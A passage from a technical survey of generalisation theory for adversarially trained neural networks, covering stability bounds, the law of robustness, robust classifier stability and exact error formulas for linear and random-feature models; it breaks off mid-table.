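With a penalty weight of 0.1, most of the reduction in the gap comes from better test accuracy, unlike in the weight-decay results for VGG networks. The gap is smallest at a weight of 0.3, but two thirds of the reduction comes from a worse fit to the training data. The network is also slightly less robust under AutoAttack than one trained without the penalty. The penalty usually gave smaller gains when added to stronger methods. It raised AutoAttack accuracy from 61.0% to 61.4% for a wide ResNet that also trained on a million generated images.

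### Stability: how much one example matters

A training method is uniformly stable at level $\beta$ if replacing any one training example changes the expected loss of the resulting network, on any input, by at most $\beta$. The expected generalisation gap is then also at most $\beta$, because a training example and a fresh one are interchangeable before training, so their expected losses differ only through the effect of training on one of them. The argument works for any loss, including the robust loss.

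Hardt, Recht and Singer (2016) bounded $\beta$ for stochastic gradient descent without an attack. They compared two runs that make the same random choices on datasets differing in one example. Most steps use the same example in both runs. If the loss is convex in the weights and its gradient changes gradually, these steps do not move the runs apart when the step size $\eta$ is small. The runs separate only when the differing example comes up, which happens once in $n$ steps on average. If the gradient has length at most $G$, then $\beta$ is at most $2\eta TG^2/n$ after $T$ steps.

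An attack breaks the argument because maximising over perturbations creates kinks in the loss. Consider one weight $w$, an input $x$ with label $+1$, and the loss $-wx$, which is linear in $w$. The robust loss is $-wx+\varepsilon|w|$, whose slope jumps by $2\varepsilon$ at $w=0$, where the worst perturbation changes sign. Suppose $x=1$, $\varepsilon=0.5$ and $\eta=0.1$, and the two runs have reached $w=0.001$ and $w=-0.001$. A clean step on the same example moves both weights by 0.1, so they stay 0.002 apart. A robust step on that example moves them to 0.051 and 0.149, which are 0.098 apart.

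*On the Algorithmic Stability of Adversarial Training* (Xing, Song and Cheng, 2021) analyses this problem using results for non-smooth convex losses. These results add a term of order $\eta\sqrt T$ to the stability bound. The term doesn't shrink as $n$ grows or depend on the attack radius, so it remains even when there is no attack.

*Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) ties the extra term to $\varepsilon$. Two worst inputs for the same example are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart. If moving the input by a distance $t$ changes the gradient in the weights by at most $\lambda t$, the jump at a kink is at most $2\lambda\varepsilon$. In the convex case, the bound on the robust gap becomes

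$$2\eta TG\left(\lambda\varepsilon+\frac Gn\right).$$

The part with $\varepsilon$ grows with training time, and more data does not reduce it. If $\lambda\varepsilon$ is 1% of $G$, this part is 500 times the clean part with 50,000 examples. The same work proves a lower bound of order $\varepsilon\sqrt T$ on the instability, so some growth with training time does occur for general losses of this kind. But an unstable method can still have a small generalisation gap. The covering bounds show that the gap goes to zero as $n$ grows for a fixed class with bounded weights, although the stability bound does not show this.

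Xing and colleagues avoid the kinks by adding random noise during training, so that the weights rarely land on one. *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2024), by Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, removes the kinks with the Moreau envelope, which replaces the loss at $w$ with the minimum over $v$ of the loss at $v$ plus a penalty $\|v-w\|_2^2/(2\mu)$. Applied to $\varepsilon|w|$, this gives the parabola $w^2/(2\mu)$ near zero and straight lines further out. With $\mu=1$ in the example above, a step on the smoothed term brings the two runs slightly closer together. The paper's algorithm is uniformly stable even for some non-convex losses, and it reduced robust overfitting in the paper's experiments.

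Xiao and colleagues object that these general analyses treat arbitrary Lipschitz functions rather than neural networks in particular. *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Training for Shallow Neural Networks with Smooth Activation* (Zhang, Wang and Arora, 2024) addresses this by showing that early stopping controls the robust gap for sufficiently wide networks with one hidden layer. The result needs no assumptions about the data distribution and holds outside the neural tangent kernel regime, in which a network behaves almost like a linear model. Smoothing with the Moreau envelope improves the bound.

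Tian and Mao (2025), in *Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training*, analyse the attack algorithm instead of the exact maximum of the loss. Their bounds depend on how much the attack's perturbations can differ between two slightly different networks. The usual $\ell_\infty$ attack uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so a tiny change in an entry near zero can reverse the full step in that coordinate. They attribute part of robust overfitting to the sign function.

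### Width and robust overfitting in the four kinds of bound

The approaches differ in what they take for granted, and in whether the guarantee can get worse while a network trains:

| Bound | Main requirement | Where width enters | Change during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rademacher | Limits on the weights, or a grid of limits, fixed in advance | In the formula or through the norms | Rises only if the norms outgrow the margins |
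| Compression | A robust fit that a few examples determine | Through the VC dimensions | None, since it isn't a bound for gradient training |
| PAC-Bayes | Margins that survive noise in the weights | Through $\sqrt m$ and the norms | Rises if the norms outgrow the margins |
| Stability | Bounded gradients that change gradually with the input | Through the constants $G$ and $\lambda$ | Rises with every step, faster for a larger radius |

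Only the stability bound includes the length of training, so it is the most natural candidate for explaining robust overfitting. It implies that stopping early should help and that the problem should get worse as $\varepsilon$ grows. It also implies that smaller steps should help, but Rice, Wong and Kolter found in 2020 that robust overfitting typically begins shortly after training lowers the step size. The formula above assumes a convex loss, which deep networks don't have, and the known non-convex versions grow faster with $T$. Because the bound is only an upper limit, it can rise at every step while the actual gap stays flat.

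Stability bounds reveal little about how width affects generalisation. The effect of adding units on $G$ and $\lambda$ depends on how the network scales its weights, and the result for shallow networks requires a large width but doesn't show that increasing it further improves generalisation. PAC-Bayes and Rademacher bounds, by contrast, usually give worse guarantees for wider networks, because the networks' norms or the factor $\sqrt m$ grow.

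## How many parameters robust interpolation needs

Another line of theory concerns how large a network must be to fit noisy data without its output changing abruptly between nearby inputs. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020), in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, conjectured an answer for networks with one hidden layer. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a version for almost any model with bounded weights.

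Both works measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant $\Lambda$, the largest change in the output per unit of Euclidean distance. If a network outputs exactly $+1$ or $-1$ on its training points, no $\ell_2$ attack of radius below $1/\Lambda$ can change the sign of any of those outputs. A small $\Lambda$ is therefore sufficient for robust interpolation but not necessary, because a network can be steep far from all the data.

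### The law of robustness, premise by premise

Take inputs of length about 1, labels between $-1$ and $1$, and the squared loss.

The labels must be noisy, meaning that $x$ doesn't fully determine $y$ and the average variance of $y$ given $x$ is $s^2>0$. No function can then have a population error below $s^2$. Without noise, the class might contain a smooth function that is right everywhere, which would fit any training set without extra parameters.

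The inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, which means that every slowly changing function is almost constant on most of the data. The first coordinate of a random point on the unit sphere, for example, can be anything from $-1$ to $1$, but its typical size is only $1/\sqrt d$, or 0.018 for $d=3{,}072$. Formally, every bounded function $f$ with Lipschitz constant $\Lambda$ must satisfy

$$\Pr\bigl(|f(x)-\mathbb E f|\ge t\bigr)\le2\exp\left(-\frac{dt^2}{2c\Lambda^2}\right)$$

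for some moderate constant $c$. Suitably scaled Gaussians and uniform distributions on spheres and cubes have this property. The theorem also allows mixtures of such distributions, as long as $n$ is much larger than the number of components.

The model must have $P$ parameters of bounded size, and a small change in them must cause only a small change in the output at every input. The result depends only logarithmically on the bounds on size and sensitivity, so these bounds can be large.

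Finally, the model's training error must be below the noise level, at most $s^2-\nu$ for some $\nu>0$, which means the model has memorised part of the noise.

Under these premises, with high probability, every such model in the class satisfies

$$\Lambda\ge C\,\frac{\nu}{s}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{P}}$$

up to the logarithm, where $C$ depends only on $c$. For a network of depth $L$, the logarithm can multiply $P$ by $L$, but this factor nearly disappears if the product of the layers' spectral norms stays moderate.

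The proof is short when the labels are coin flips and the fit is exact. The mean of any function fixed before seeing the data is at least 1 away from one of the labels $\pm 1$, so by isoperimetry the function takes that label's value with probability at most about $\exp(-d/\Lambda^2)$. Roughly half of the training points have that label, so the function fits the whole sample with probability at most about $\exp(-nd/\Lambda^2)$. The probability that some function in a class of $N$ fits is at most $N$ times this bound, which is tiny unless $\log N$ is at least of order $nd/\Lambda^2$. A cover of the parameter space reduces the infinite class to a finite one with $\log N$ of order $P$, and rearranging gives the law.

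Bubeck and Sellke also restate the argument as a bound on Rademacher complexity. For $N$ bounded functions with Lipschitz constant $\Lambda$, the clean complexity is at most of order $1/\sqrt n$ or $\Lambda\sqrt{\log N/(nd)}$, whichever is larger. Isoperimetry thus reduces the usual parameter-counting bound $\sqrt{P/n}$ to about $\Lambda/\sqrt d$ times its size.

### A necessary condition

The law rules out smooth fits by small models, but it doesn't guarantee that a model with $nd$ parameters is smooth, or that gradient training would find a smooth fit if one exists. It also doesn't bound test error. The construction that shows $nd$ to be nearly the right number also shows that a robust interpolator can fail to generalise. In the distributions that Bubeck and Sellke consider, training points are at least 1 apart with high probability, so one can place a smooth bump of height $y_i$ and radius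 1 around each $x_i$. The sum of these bumps fits every label with a constant $\Lambda$, and $n(d+1)$ numbers describe it. But a new point is usually farther than 1 from every training point, so the function returns 0 there.

Stopping training at the noise level avoids the law, because the model then no longer meets the last premise. Compressing a large network into a small one does not avoid it, because the bound for the small network improves by at most a logarithm of the large network's size.

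For CIFAR-10, $nd=50{,}000\times3{,}072$, or about 154 million. The VGG-16 discussed earlier has about 15 million weights, so $\sqrt{nd/P}$ is 3.2, leaving out constants and logarithms. This doesn't rule out robustness to the usual attacks, which are short compared with the distances between images. If pixel values typically differ from the average image by a quarter of their range, an image lies about 14 from the average, while an $\ell_\infty$ attack of radius $8/255$ moves it by at most 1.74. After rescaling so that 14 becomes 1, a Lipschitz constant of 8 is small enough to withstand any perturbation of that length, and $\sqrt{nd/P}$ drops to 8 at only 2.4 million parameters. The full $nd$ applies to perturbations about as large as the spread of the data itself. (This treats the images as if they satisfied isoperimetry in pixel space, which is unlikely.)

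### Whether $d$ is the number of pixels

Natural images occupy a small part of pixel space, so the number of pixels is probably larger than the right $d$ for the law. Bubeck and Sellke accept this and hope that the law holds with an effective dimension instead. They prove it for data spread evenly over certain positively curved surfaces, where the dimension of the surface replaces $d$.

Bubeck and Sellke compare their law with results for the MNIST networks of Mądry and colleagues, whose robust accuracy jumps from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reaches 95% at around 3 million. With 60,000 images and an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law predicts that roughly 1 to 10 million parameters are needed. This is closer to the observed 3 million than the 60,000 given by the classical rule of one parameter per example, but Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison highly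 speculative. The experiments also measure robust test accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, whereas the law concerns training error and an $\ell_2$ Lipschitz constant.

For ImageNet, a collection of 14 million larger photographs, they assume an effective dimension a couple of orders of magnitude below the 200,000 raw coordinates. The law then requires 10 to 100 billion parameters, compared with 100 million to 1 billion in the robust networks of the time. They raise the possibility that networks were simply too small for robust ImageNet models to exist. But they also cite an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet's dimension, which makes $nd$ 560 million, within the range of networks already trained. They caution that data on a small surface can behave as if its dimension were larger, so neither number is settled. Until someone can measure the right $d$, we can't use the law to tell whether a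 particular network is too small.

### Bounded weights and the original conjecture

Under the 2020 conjecture, a network with $m$ hidden units that fits random labels must have $\Lambda$ of order at least $\sqrt{n/m}$, however large its weights. Such a network has about $md$ parameters, so this is the same rate as $\sqrt{nd/P}$. About $n/d$ units are enough to memorise generic data, but if the conjecture holds, a smooth fit would need about $n$. A smooth fit is easy with one unit per example. On the unit sphere, the hidden unit $10\,y_i\,\rho(x_i\cdot x-0.9)$ equals $y_i$ at $x_i$ and is zero outside a small cap around it.

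*A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks* (2021) derived the conjectured rate for bounded weights from standard Rademacher complexity bounds. In general, the law needs some limit on the weights, because a single unbounded weight can index an enormous list of smooth functions. Bubeck and Sellke use this fact to construct a three-layer network, with a specially designed activation function, that violates the law.

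For one hidden layer of ReLU units, the limit on the weights is unnecessary. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, proved the conjecture for ReLU and other piecewise-linear activations, up to one logarithmic factor. Each ReLU unit puts a crease in the function along a hyperplane, where the slope jumps. Creases on different hyperplanes can't cancel, so no jump on a ball can exceed $2\Lambda$. A function with a small $\Lambda$ can therefore be rewritten with bounded weights, however large the original weights were, and the proof covers these rewritten functions instead of the original parameters. The number of distinct creases can also replace $m$ in the bound, so redundant units don't help. The argument does not work for smooth activations, which have no creases.

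### Data without isoperimetry

In *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022) assume only that the inputs lie in a bounded region. Their bound for $P$ parameters is of order $\nu\sqrt{n/P}$, in any norm. The factor $\sqrt d$ disappears because a Lipschitz function on arbitrary bounded data need not be nearly constant. They conclude that $P$ of order $n$ may be enough for robust interpolation, and point out that models with a million parameters can robustly fit CIFAR-10.

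A weaker lower bound doesn't show that fewer parameters suffice, though, and the bound of Wu and colleagues is less informative than it appears. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) explain why some assumption on the data is needed. A function with values between $-1$ and $1$ is already unlikely to match random noise, whatever its Lipschitz constant. On a unit ball with no further assumptions, knowing $\Lambda$ improves on this only if $\Lambda$ is below 1. Up to constants, Wu and colleagues' bound exceeds 1 only when $P$ is so far below $n$ that no member of the class could fit the noise. Under isoperimetry, the original law is informative because it rules out a smooth fit across the wide range of $P$ between $n$ and $nd$, where fitting is still possible.

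Wu and colleagues also call their rate tight, citing the two-layer networks of Bubeck and colleagues. But those networks achieve $\sqrt{n/m}$ with $m$ hidden units, or $\sqrt{nd/P}$ with $P$ parameters, so they don't show that $\sqrt{n/P}$ is attainable.

Their second theorem holds for every function, no matter how many parameters it has. Fitting below the noise level requires

$$\Lambda\ge C\,\nu\,n^{1/d},$$

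apart from a confidence term. The proof uses the Rademacher complexity of all bounded functions with Lipschitz constant $\Lambda$, which is at most of order $\Lambda n^{-1/d}$. Fitting noise creates a train-test gap of at least $\nu$, which again forces a minimum complexity. Geometrically, more points in the same region have to lie closer together, and noisy labels on close neighbours force steep slopes. Wu and colleagues call this a curse of big data. At realistic sizes it has no effect: for CIFAR-10, $n^{1/d}$ is barely above 1, and with their constants the theorem only says that $\Lambda$ is at least about $0.0013\,\nu$.

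### From smooth fitting to the robust gap

Bubeck and Sellke call the relation between training error, worst-case smoothness and robust generalisation a "fantastic open problem". *Does Order Matter* studies this problem for the squared loss and $\ell_2$ attacks.

It starts from the fact that a model which overfits clean data must have a robust gap too. An attack of radius $\varepsilon$ can move the output by at most $\Lambda\varepsilon$, so the robust training risk is at most $(\sqrt{R_n(f)}+\Lambda\varepsilon)^2$. The robust population risk is at least the clean one, which is at least $s^2$. Hence

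$$\tilde R(f)-\tilde R_n(f)\ge s^2-\left(\sqrt{R_n(f)}+\Lambda\varepsilon\right)^2.$$

The robust gap is at least 0.21 when $s^2=0.25$, the clean fit is perfect, $\Lambda=2$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$. The same formula gives 0.25 with no attack. Because the guaranteed gap shrinks as the radius grows, it comes entirely from the memorised noise and does not show that attacks make generalisation harder.

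The next result bounds the complexity from above, using two envelopes of a function. Let the upper envelope $f^+(x)$ be the highest value of $f$ within the attack radius $\varepsilon$ of $x$, and the lower envelope $f^-(x)$ the lowest. The robust squared loss of $f$ is always the larger of the two envelopes' clean losses. For example, if $f(x)=x/2$ on the line and $\varepsilon=0.4$, the envelopes are $x/2+0.2$ and $x/2-0.2$. At $x=0.2$ with label 0.3, $f$ has a clean loss of 0.04, but the upper envelope has a loss of 0 and the lower one has a loss of 0.16, so the robust loss is 0.16.

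Taking envelopes does not increase a function's Lipschitz constant or range. If the class contains all functions with values between $-1$ and $1$ and Lipschitz constant at most $\Lambda$, it therefore also contains their envelopes. The Rademacher complexity of pairwise maxima of functions from two classes is at most the sum of the classes' complexities, so an attack of any radius can at most double the complexity of the losses. The lower bound on $\Lambda$ therefore remains of order $n^{1/d}$.

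This differs from the linear theorems, in which the complexity grows with $\varepsilon$ without limit, because the function classes are different. The envelopes of $x/2$ have offsets, so an attack introduces functions that a class of linear functions through the origin doesn't contain. The Lipschitz class already contains every such offset, and its values stay between $-1$ and $1$. It is also so large that an attack may be unable to increase its complexity. If the labels are $\pm1$ and the training points are at least $2/\Lambda$ apart, the class can fit every pattern of labels, so its clean complexity is already at the maximum.

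*Does Order Matter* then restricts the class to functions whose squared robust loss averages at most $r$ over the data distribution. For inputs in a unit ball with $d\ge3$, the complexity of this smaller class is at most a constant depending on $d$ times

$$(1+\Lambda)\,n^{-1/d}+\sqrt{r/n}.$$

The radius does not appear in this upper bound either. It appears in the lower bound on $\Lambda$, which the paper derives by combining the upper bound with the forced gap. As $n$ grows, that lower bound approaches $(s-\sqrt{s^2-\nu})/\varepsilon$, whereas the bound without an attack grows like $n^{1/d}$.

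The paper attributes the dependence on radius to a closer look at the functions training might reach. A simpler explanation is that the proof subtracts $\Lambda\varepsilon$ when it bounds the gap from below. Clean losses never exceed robust ones, so the restricted functions also satisfy the theorem's conditions at $\varepsilon=0$, where its conclusion is at least as strong as the one that depends on radius.

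The localised bound does not depend on the parameter count $P$, because the function class contains all bounded Lipschitz functions, whether or not a network of a given size can compute them. According to the paper, $P$ would enter only with further assumptions such as isoperimetry. The part of the open problem that matters most for overparameterisation, whether extra parameters narrow the robust gap, therefore remains unresolved.

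### A version for classifiers

The Lipschitz constant $\Lambda$ is an awkward measure for classification because rescaling a network's scores changes $\Lambda$ but not the predictions. von Berg and colleagues replace it with class stability, the average distance from an input to the nearest input that the classifier labels differently. A classifier's output jumps at the decision boundary, but the signed distance to the boundary has Lipschitz constant 1, so isoperimetry applies to this distance.

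Consider a finite class of $N$ classifiers with $\log N\ge n$, and suppose that even the best of them has an error of $R^*>0$ on the data distribution. Under mild regularity conditions, with high probability, any classifier in the class whose training error is below $R^*-\nu$ has a class stability of at most order

$$\frac1\nu\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{nd}}$$

or $\sqrt{\log(1/\nu)/d}$, whichever is larger. Since $\log N$ plays the role of $P$, a classifier with about as many parameters as examples can have a stability of at most order $1/\sqrt d$. A stability that does not shrink with the dimension takes about $nd$ parameters.

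Isoperimetry limits stability regardless of the number of parameters. A hyperplane through the centre of the unit sphere splits the data in half, and the average distance to it is about $0.8/\sqrt d$. A classifier that gives each label to a fixed share of the inputs can be more stable than this by at most a constant factor. Only a classifier that gives nearly all inputs the same label, with small exceptions around individual training points, can be much more stable. The theorem does limit such classifiers, but they are an unrealistic model of image recognition. It applies more naturally to a mixture of clusters, where the classifier would give nearly all of each cluster one label. Von Berg and colleagues say this extension is straightforward.

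An infinite class needs a stronger measure than class stability, because a cover of the score functions does not yield a cover of the classifiers. For example, the score functions $w\tanh(x)$ with $w=0.001$ and $w=-0.001$ are almost identical but give opposite predictions nearly everywhere. Von Berg and colleagues use the average size of the score divided by its Lipschitz constant, which never exceeds the class stability. With this measure, they prove the same dependence on $P$ and $nd$.

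They trained fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers and widths from 128 to 2,048 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, all to at least 99% training accuracy. They estimated stability by enlarging an attack until the prediction changed, which can only overestimate the true distance. Both measures rose with width and then levelled off, as test accuracy did. Weight norms did not follow this trend. Class stability also grew with width in MNIST networks whose units output only 0 or 1, even though these networks have no useful Lipschitz constant.

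These results agree with the direction of the theorem but don't test its threshold. The widest eight-layer network for CIFAR-10 has about 36 million weights, less than a quarter of $nd$, so stability levelled off well before the point where the law would stop limiting it. Von Berg and colleagues think the networks had approached the stability of the best classifier available to them. That classifier would be a poor one, since test accuracy was only around 50%. In a further test on Gaussian data, increasing the variance weakened the concentration that isoperimetry describes, and beyond some point the widest networks became less stable.

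### Robust training error and robust test error

Fitting the training set robustly and predicting robustly on new data can require very different network sizes. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, study ReLU networks for two classes whose closest points are a distance $\tau$ apart, under $\ell_2$ or $\ell_\infty$ attacks. Leaving out logarithms, their bounds on the number of parameters are:

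| Goal | Always enough | Needed in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| No robust training error | $nd$ | $\sqrt{nd}$ |
| Low robust test error | Exponential in $d$ | Exponential in $d$, even for linearly separable classes |
| Low robust test error, data on a $k$-dimensional surface | Exponential in $k$ | Exponential in $k$ |

The first row assumes an attack radius below $\tau/4$ and doesn't involve a Lipschitz constant. For CIFAR-10, its two entries are about 154 million and 12,000. The dataset's 50,000 training examples fall between them, so the row doesn't establish whether robust fitting needs more parameters than examples.

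The exponential lower bound for separable classes follows from a simple arrangement of points. In two dimensions, a few points are evenly spaced along a horizontal line at height $1/2$, each slightly above the line if its label is $+1$ and slightly below if it is $-1$. The line separates the classes, and the points are far apart. But an attacker can move every point onto the line, so a robust classifier must predict the label from the horizontal position alone.

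In $d$ dimensions with $K$ positions per axis there are $K^{d-1}$ positions, and the labels can follow any pattern. If networks with $P$ parameters could classify every pattern robustly, they could label these positions in every possible way, so their VC dimension would be at least $K^{d-1}$. The VC dimension of ReLU networks grows only polynomially with $P$, so $P$ must grow exponentially with $d$. A counting argument extends this to classifiers with a small constant error. For $d=3{,}072$ and classes separated by half the pixel range, $P$ must be of order $10^{154}$.

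Li and colleagues conjecture that robust test accuracy drops because practical networks have limited expressive power, not because of the training algorithms. However, their construction doesn't isolate network size as the obstacle. The attack erases the one coordinate that reveals the label, and the label at an unseen position is arbitrary, so a learner would also need examples from a large share of the $K^{d-1}$ positions, no matter how many parameters it had. There is also no evidence that the robust labels of real images follow such an arbitrary pattern.

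If the data lie on a well-behaved surface of dimension $k$, a network of size exponential in roughly $k\log d$, rather than $d$, is sufficient. This guarantee assumes that the attacker's perturbed inputs also stay on the surface, but ordinary pixel attacks move them off it. The matching lower bound is of order $(\tau\sqrt{d/k})^{-k/2}$. For $k=10$ and the 784 pixels of MNIST, it exceeds 1 only if the $\ell_\infty$ distance $\tau$ between the two classes is below about 0.11, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

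## Robust error as parameters are added: linear and random-feature models

For a few simple models, researchers can calculate the robust test error itself instead of bounding it. They let $n$, $d$ and $P$ grow together at fixed ratios. In that limit the randomness of the training set averages out, and the error converges to a number that depends on the ratios, the noise and the radius. A formula for this limit can show whether adding parameters raises or lowers the error, which an upper bound cannot do. These calculations apply only in narrow settings, usually with Gaussian inputs, labels that depend linearly on the inputs, and a convex training problem.

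The main tool is the convex Gaussian minimax theorem. It replaces a training problem that contains a large random data matrix with one that contains only two random vectors but has the same limiting solution. The second problem reduces to one over a few scalars, such as the length of the learned weights.

### The attack as a changing ridge penalty

Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, studied a linear predictor $w\cdot x$ under an $\ell_2$ attack, with squared loss and standard Gaussian inputs. The attacker can shift the prediction by up to $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$ and always shifts it away from the label. Adversarial training therefore minimises

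$$\frac1{2n}\sum_{i=1}^n\bigl(|y_i-w\cdot x_i|+\varepsilon\|w\|_2\bigr)^2.$$

On a new example the clean residual is Gaussian. If $M^2$ is the clean error, the average absolute residual is $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,M\approx0.8M$, and the robust error is

$$M^2+1.6\,\varepsilon\|w\|_2M+\varepsilon^2\|w\|_2^2.$$

The robust error therefore depends only on $M$ and $\|w\|_2$. The theorem gives their limits for the trained weights as the solution of an optimisation problem over five scalars.

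Differentiating the formula shows what the attack does to training. Apart from a change in step size, the gradient is that of ordinary least squares with a ridge penalty, which shrinks the weights in proportion to their size. The strength of this penalty is

$$\frac{\varepsilon^2+0.8\,\varepsilon M/\|w\|_2}{1+0.8\,\varepsilon\|w\|_2/M}.$$

At $\varepsilon=0.1$ it is 0.083 when $\|w\|_2=M$ and 0.010 when $\|w\|_2=10M$, so it shrinks as the fit improves. Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, proved that the same holds at each step of stochastic gradient descent. Up to constants that do not depend on $d$, the risk evolves as in ordinary least squares with an adaptive step size and an adaptive ridge penalty. If the ratio $\|w\|_2/M$ stabilises, the weights converge to a ridge solution. Sabelli also showed that no constant step size guarantees steady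 progress towards the best robust weights, although some constant step size does in noiseless ordinary least squares. Under attack, the loss is positive even at the true weights, so the random steps don't shrink to zero there.

Sabelli's training uses each example once, so there is no training set to overfit. Javanmard and colleagues analyse training that reuses the data, where overparameterisation does matter. When $P>n$, a small training radius lowers the clean error, as a ridge penalty would. With plenty of data, increasing the radius soon starts to raise the clean error. The clean error of the adversarially trained model also shows double descent, peaking where the model has just enough parameters to fit the data and falling again beyond that point. The peak is near $P=n$ for small radii and moves to higher $P/n$ for larger ones. The lowest error, however, is on the underparameterised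 side.

The peak probably shifts because the model needs more parameters to interpolate under a stronger attack. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) connects adversarial training to minimum-norm interpolators, the smallest weights that fit the data exactly. Shrinking these weights slightly lowers the loss by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon^2$, but the resulting residuals raise it by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$, so the exact fit has the lower loss when the attack radius $\varepsilon$ is small enough. The largest such radius grows roughly like $\sqrt{P/n}$ when $P$ is much larger than $n$.

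### Random features: the model and its formula

In a linear model $P$ equals $d$, so one can't add parameters without adding inputs. Random-feature models separate the two. Hassani and Javanmard (2022), in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, analysed networks with one hidden layer,

$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^Pv_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x),\qquad\sigma(t)=\max(t,0)-\frac1{\sqrt{2\pi}},$$

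where the $w_j$ are random unit vectors that stay fixed. Training adjusts only the $P$ output weights $v_j$, by minimising the average over the training set of

$$\frac12\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}\bigl(y_i-f(x_i+\delta)\bigr)^2$$

with no other regulariser. The labels are $y=\beta\cdot x$ plus noise of variance $s^2$, with $\|\beta\|_2=1$ and standard Gaussian inputs.

The worst attack on a ReLU network has no exact formula. In high dimensions, though, an attack of fixed radius switches only a negligible share of the hidden units on or off, so the network is almost linear within that radius. The worst attack therefore shifts the output by about $\varepsilon$ times the length of the gradient, $S$, which is nearly the same for almost all examples.

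The second step splits each hidden unit's output into a linear part, $\frac12w_j\cdot x$, and a remainder. Hassani and Javanmard prove that replacing the remainders with independent Gaussian noise leaves the limiting error unchanged. Write $u=\frac12\sum_jv_jw_j$ for the slope of the linear function that the network has learned. In the limit their expressions reduce to

$$M^2=s^2+\|u-\beta\|_2^2+0.091\,\|v\|_2^2,\qquad S^2=\|u\|_2^2+\tfrac14\|v\|_2^2,$$

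and the robust error is $M^2+1.6\,\varepsilon SM+\varepsilon^2S^2$, as in the linear model with $S$ in place of $\|w\|_2$. The theorem again finds $M$ and $S$ from a five-variable problem. It splits $M^2$ into the lowest clean error that $P$ random features could reach with unlimited data and the excess that comes from finite data and the attack.

### How the robust error moves with $P/n$

Without an attack, the error peaks at $P=n$ and is lowest at infinite $P/n$. The attack changes this:

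- With $n=3d$, no noise and a radius up to 0.5, the robust error is lowest at a finite $P/n$ above 1 and then rises. With noise variance 0.5, the same happens for radii up to 0.05.
- At $\varepsilon=0.1$ and with more data per input dimension, the best $P/n$ can fall below 1. In one setting with $n=100d$ or more, the error rises over the whole plotted range.
- For radii of 1 or more with $n=3d$, the error first rises, peaks at some $P/n$ above 1 and then declines. It never falls below $1+s^2$, the error of a predictor that always outputs zero.

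Gradient descent with $d=100$ and $n=300$ closely matched the predicted curves. Hassani and Javanmard conclude that high overparameterisation can hurt robust generalisation, and suggest that an underparameterised model may do better because it fits the data less exactly and has a smaller slope.

The formulas for $M$ and $S$ allow a more specific explanation, which the paper does not give. A wide network can fit the labels by learning the true slope, $u=\beta$, or by keeping $u$ at zero and memorising each label through the noise-like remainders. Without an attack, gradient descent from zero converges to the fit with the smallest $\|v\|_2^2$. When $P$ is large, learning the slope requires a $\|v\|_2^2$ of about $4d/P$, while memorising labels of variance 1 requires about $11n/P$. Learning the slope therefore gives a smaller norm whenever $n$ is larger than about $0.4d$.

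Adversarial training instead favours a small $S^2$. The true function contributes 1 to it however wide the network is, but pure memorisation contributes only

$$\frac{2.75\,(1+s^2)}{P/n-1-d/n},$$

which vanishes as $P/n$ grows. The memorising fit has a robust training loss of $\frac12\varepsilon^2S^2$, and no weights with a larger $S$ can achieve a lower loss. The trained network's $S$ is therefore at most that of the memorising fit, and since $\|u\|_2\le S$, the network has to give up most of the true slope.

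We can check this against the noiseless curves with $n=3d$. At $P/n=100$, the bound gives $S\le0.17$, so the clean error is at least $(1-0.17)^2=0.69$. At $P/n=1{,}000$, it is at least 0.90. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, the true function has a robust error of only 0.01, and no linear predictor does better. If the robust error is low at moderate $P/n$, it must therefore rise as $P/n$ grows, as it does in the published curves. The bound on $S$ does not depend on $\varepsilon$, so the robust error eventually returns to $1+s^2$ for every fixed positive radius. This also explains why the curves for strong attacks fall after their peak.

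The extra parameters provide the kind of smooth fit that only large models can achieve under the law of robustness, but the fit is smooth here because the network no longer uses the relationship between $x$ and $y$.

At strong radii, the comparison with the zero predictor is weaker evidence against overparameterisation than it looks, because little or no improvement on that predictor is possible. Starting from zero, a small slope of length $t$ lowers the clean error by at most $2t$, to first order, while the attack adds at least $1.6\,\varepsilon\sqrt{1+s^2}\,t$. Since the robust error is convex in the weights, no network in the class can beat the zero predictor once $\varepsilon$ exceeds $1.25/\sqrt{1+s^2}$, whatever its width. Even at $\varepsilon=1$ without noise, the best linear predictor has a robust error of 0.90, compared with 1 for the zero predictor. The curves for weak attacks are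 better evidence, because much better predictors exist there and training does not find them.

### Avoiding interpolation without noise

Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, kept the number of parameters fixed and asked whether the model should fit the data exactly. They allowed only consistent perturbations, which are orthogonal to the true weights and so never change the correct answer. They trained on clean data, either with a ridge penalty or in the limit as the penalty goes to zero, which gives the minimum-norm interpolator.

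Let $a$ be the squared error of the learned weights along the true direction and $b$ their squared length in all other directions. When the true weights have length 1 and there is no noise, the robust error is

$$a+(1+\varepsilon^2)\,b+1.6\,\varepsilon\sqrt{b\,(a+b)}.$$

The attack makes $b$ more expensive than $a$. In the overparameterised case a small ridge penalty reduces $b$ by almost exactly as much as it increases $a$, so it lowers the robust error. Without an attack, the two errors count equally and the best penalty is zero. Evaluating the theorem's expressions at $\varepsilon=0.4$ gives:

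| $d/n$ | Robust error, interpolator | Robust error, best ridge penalty | Zero predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
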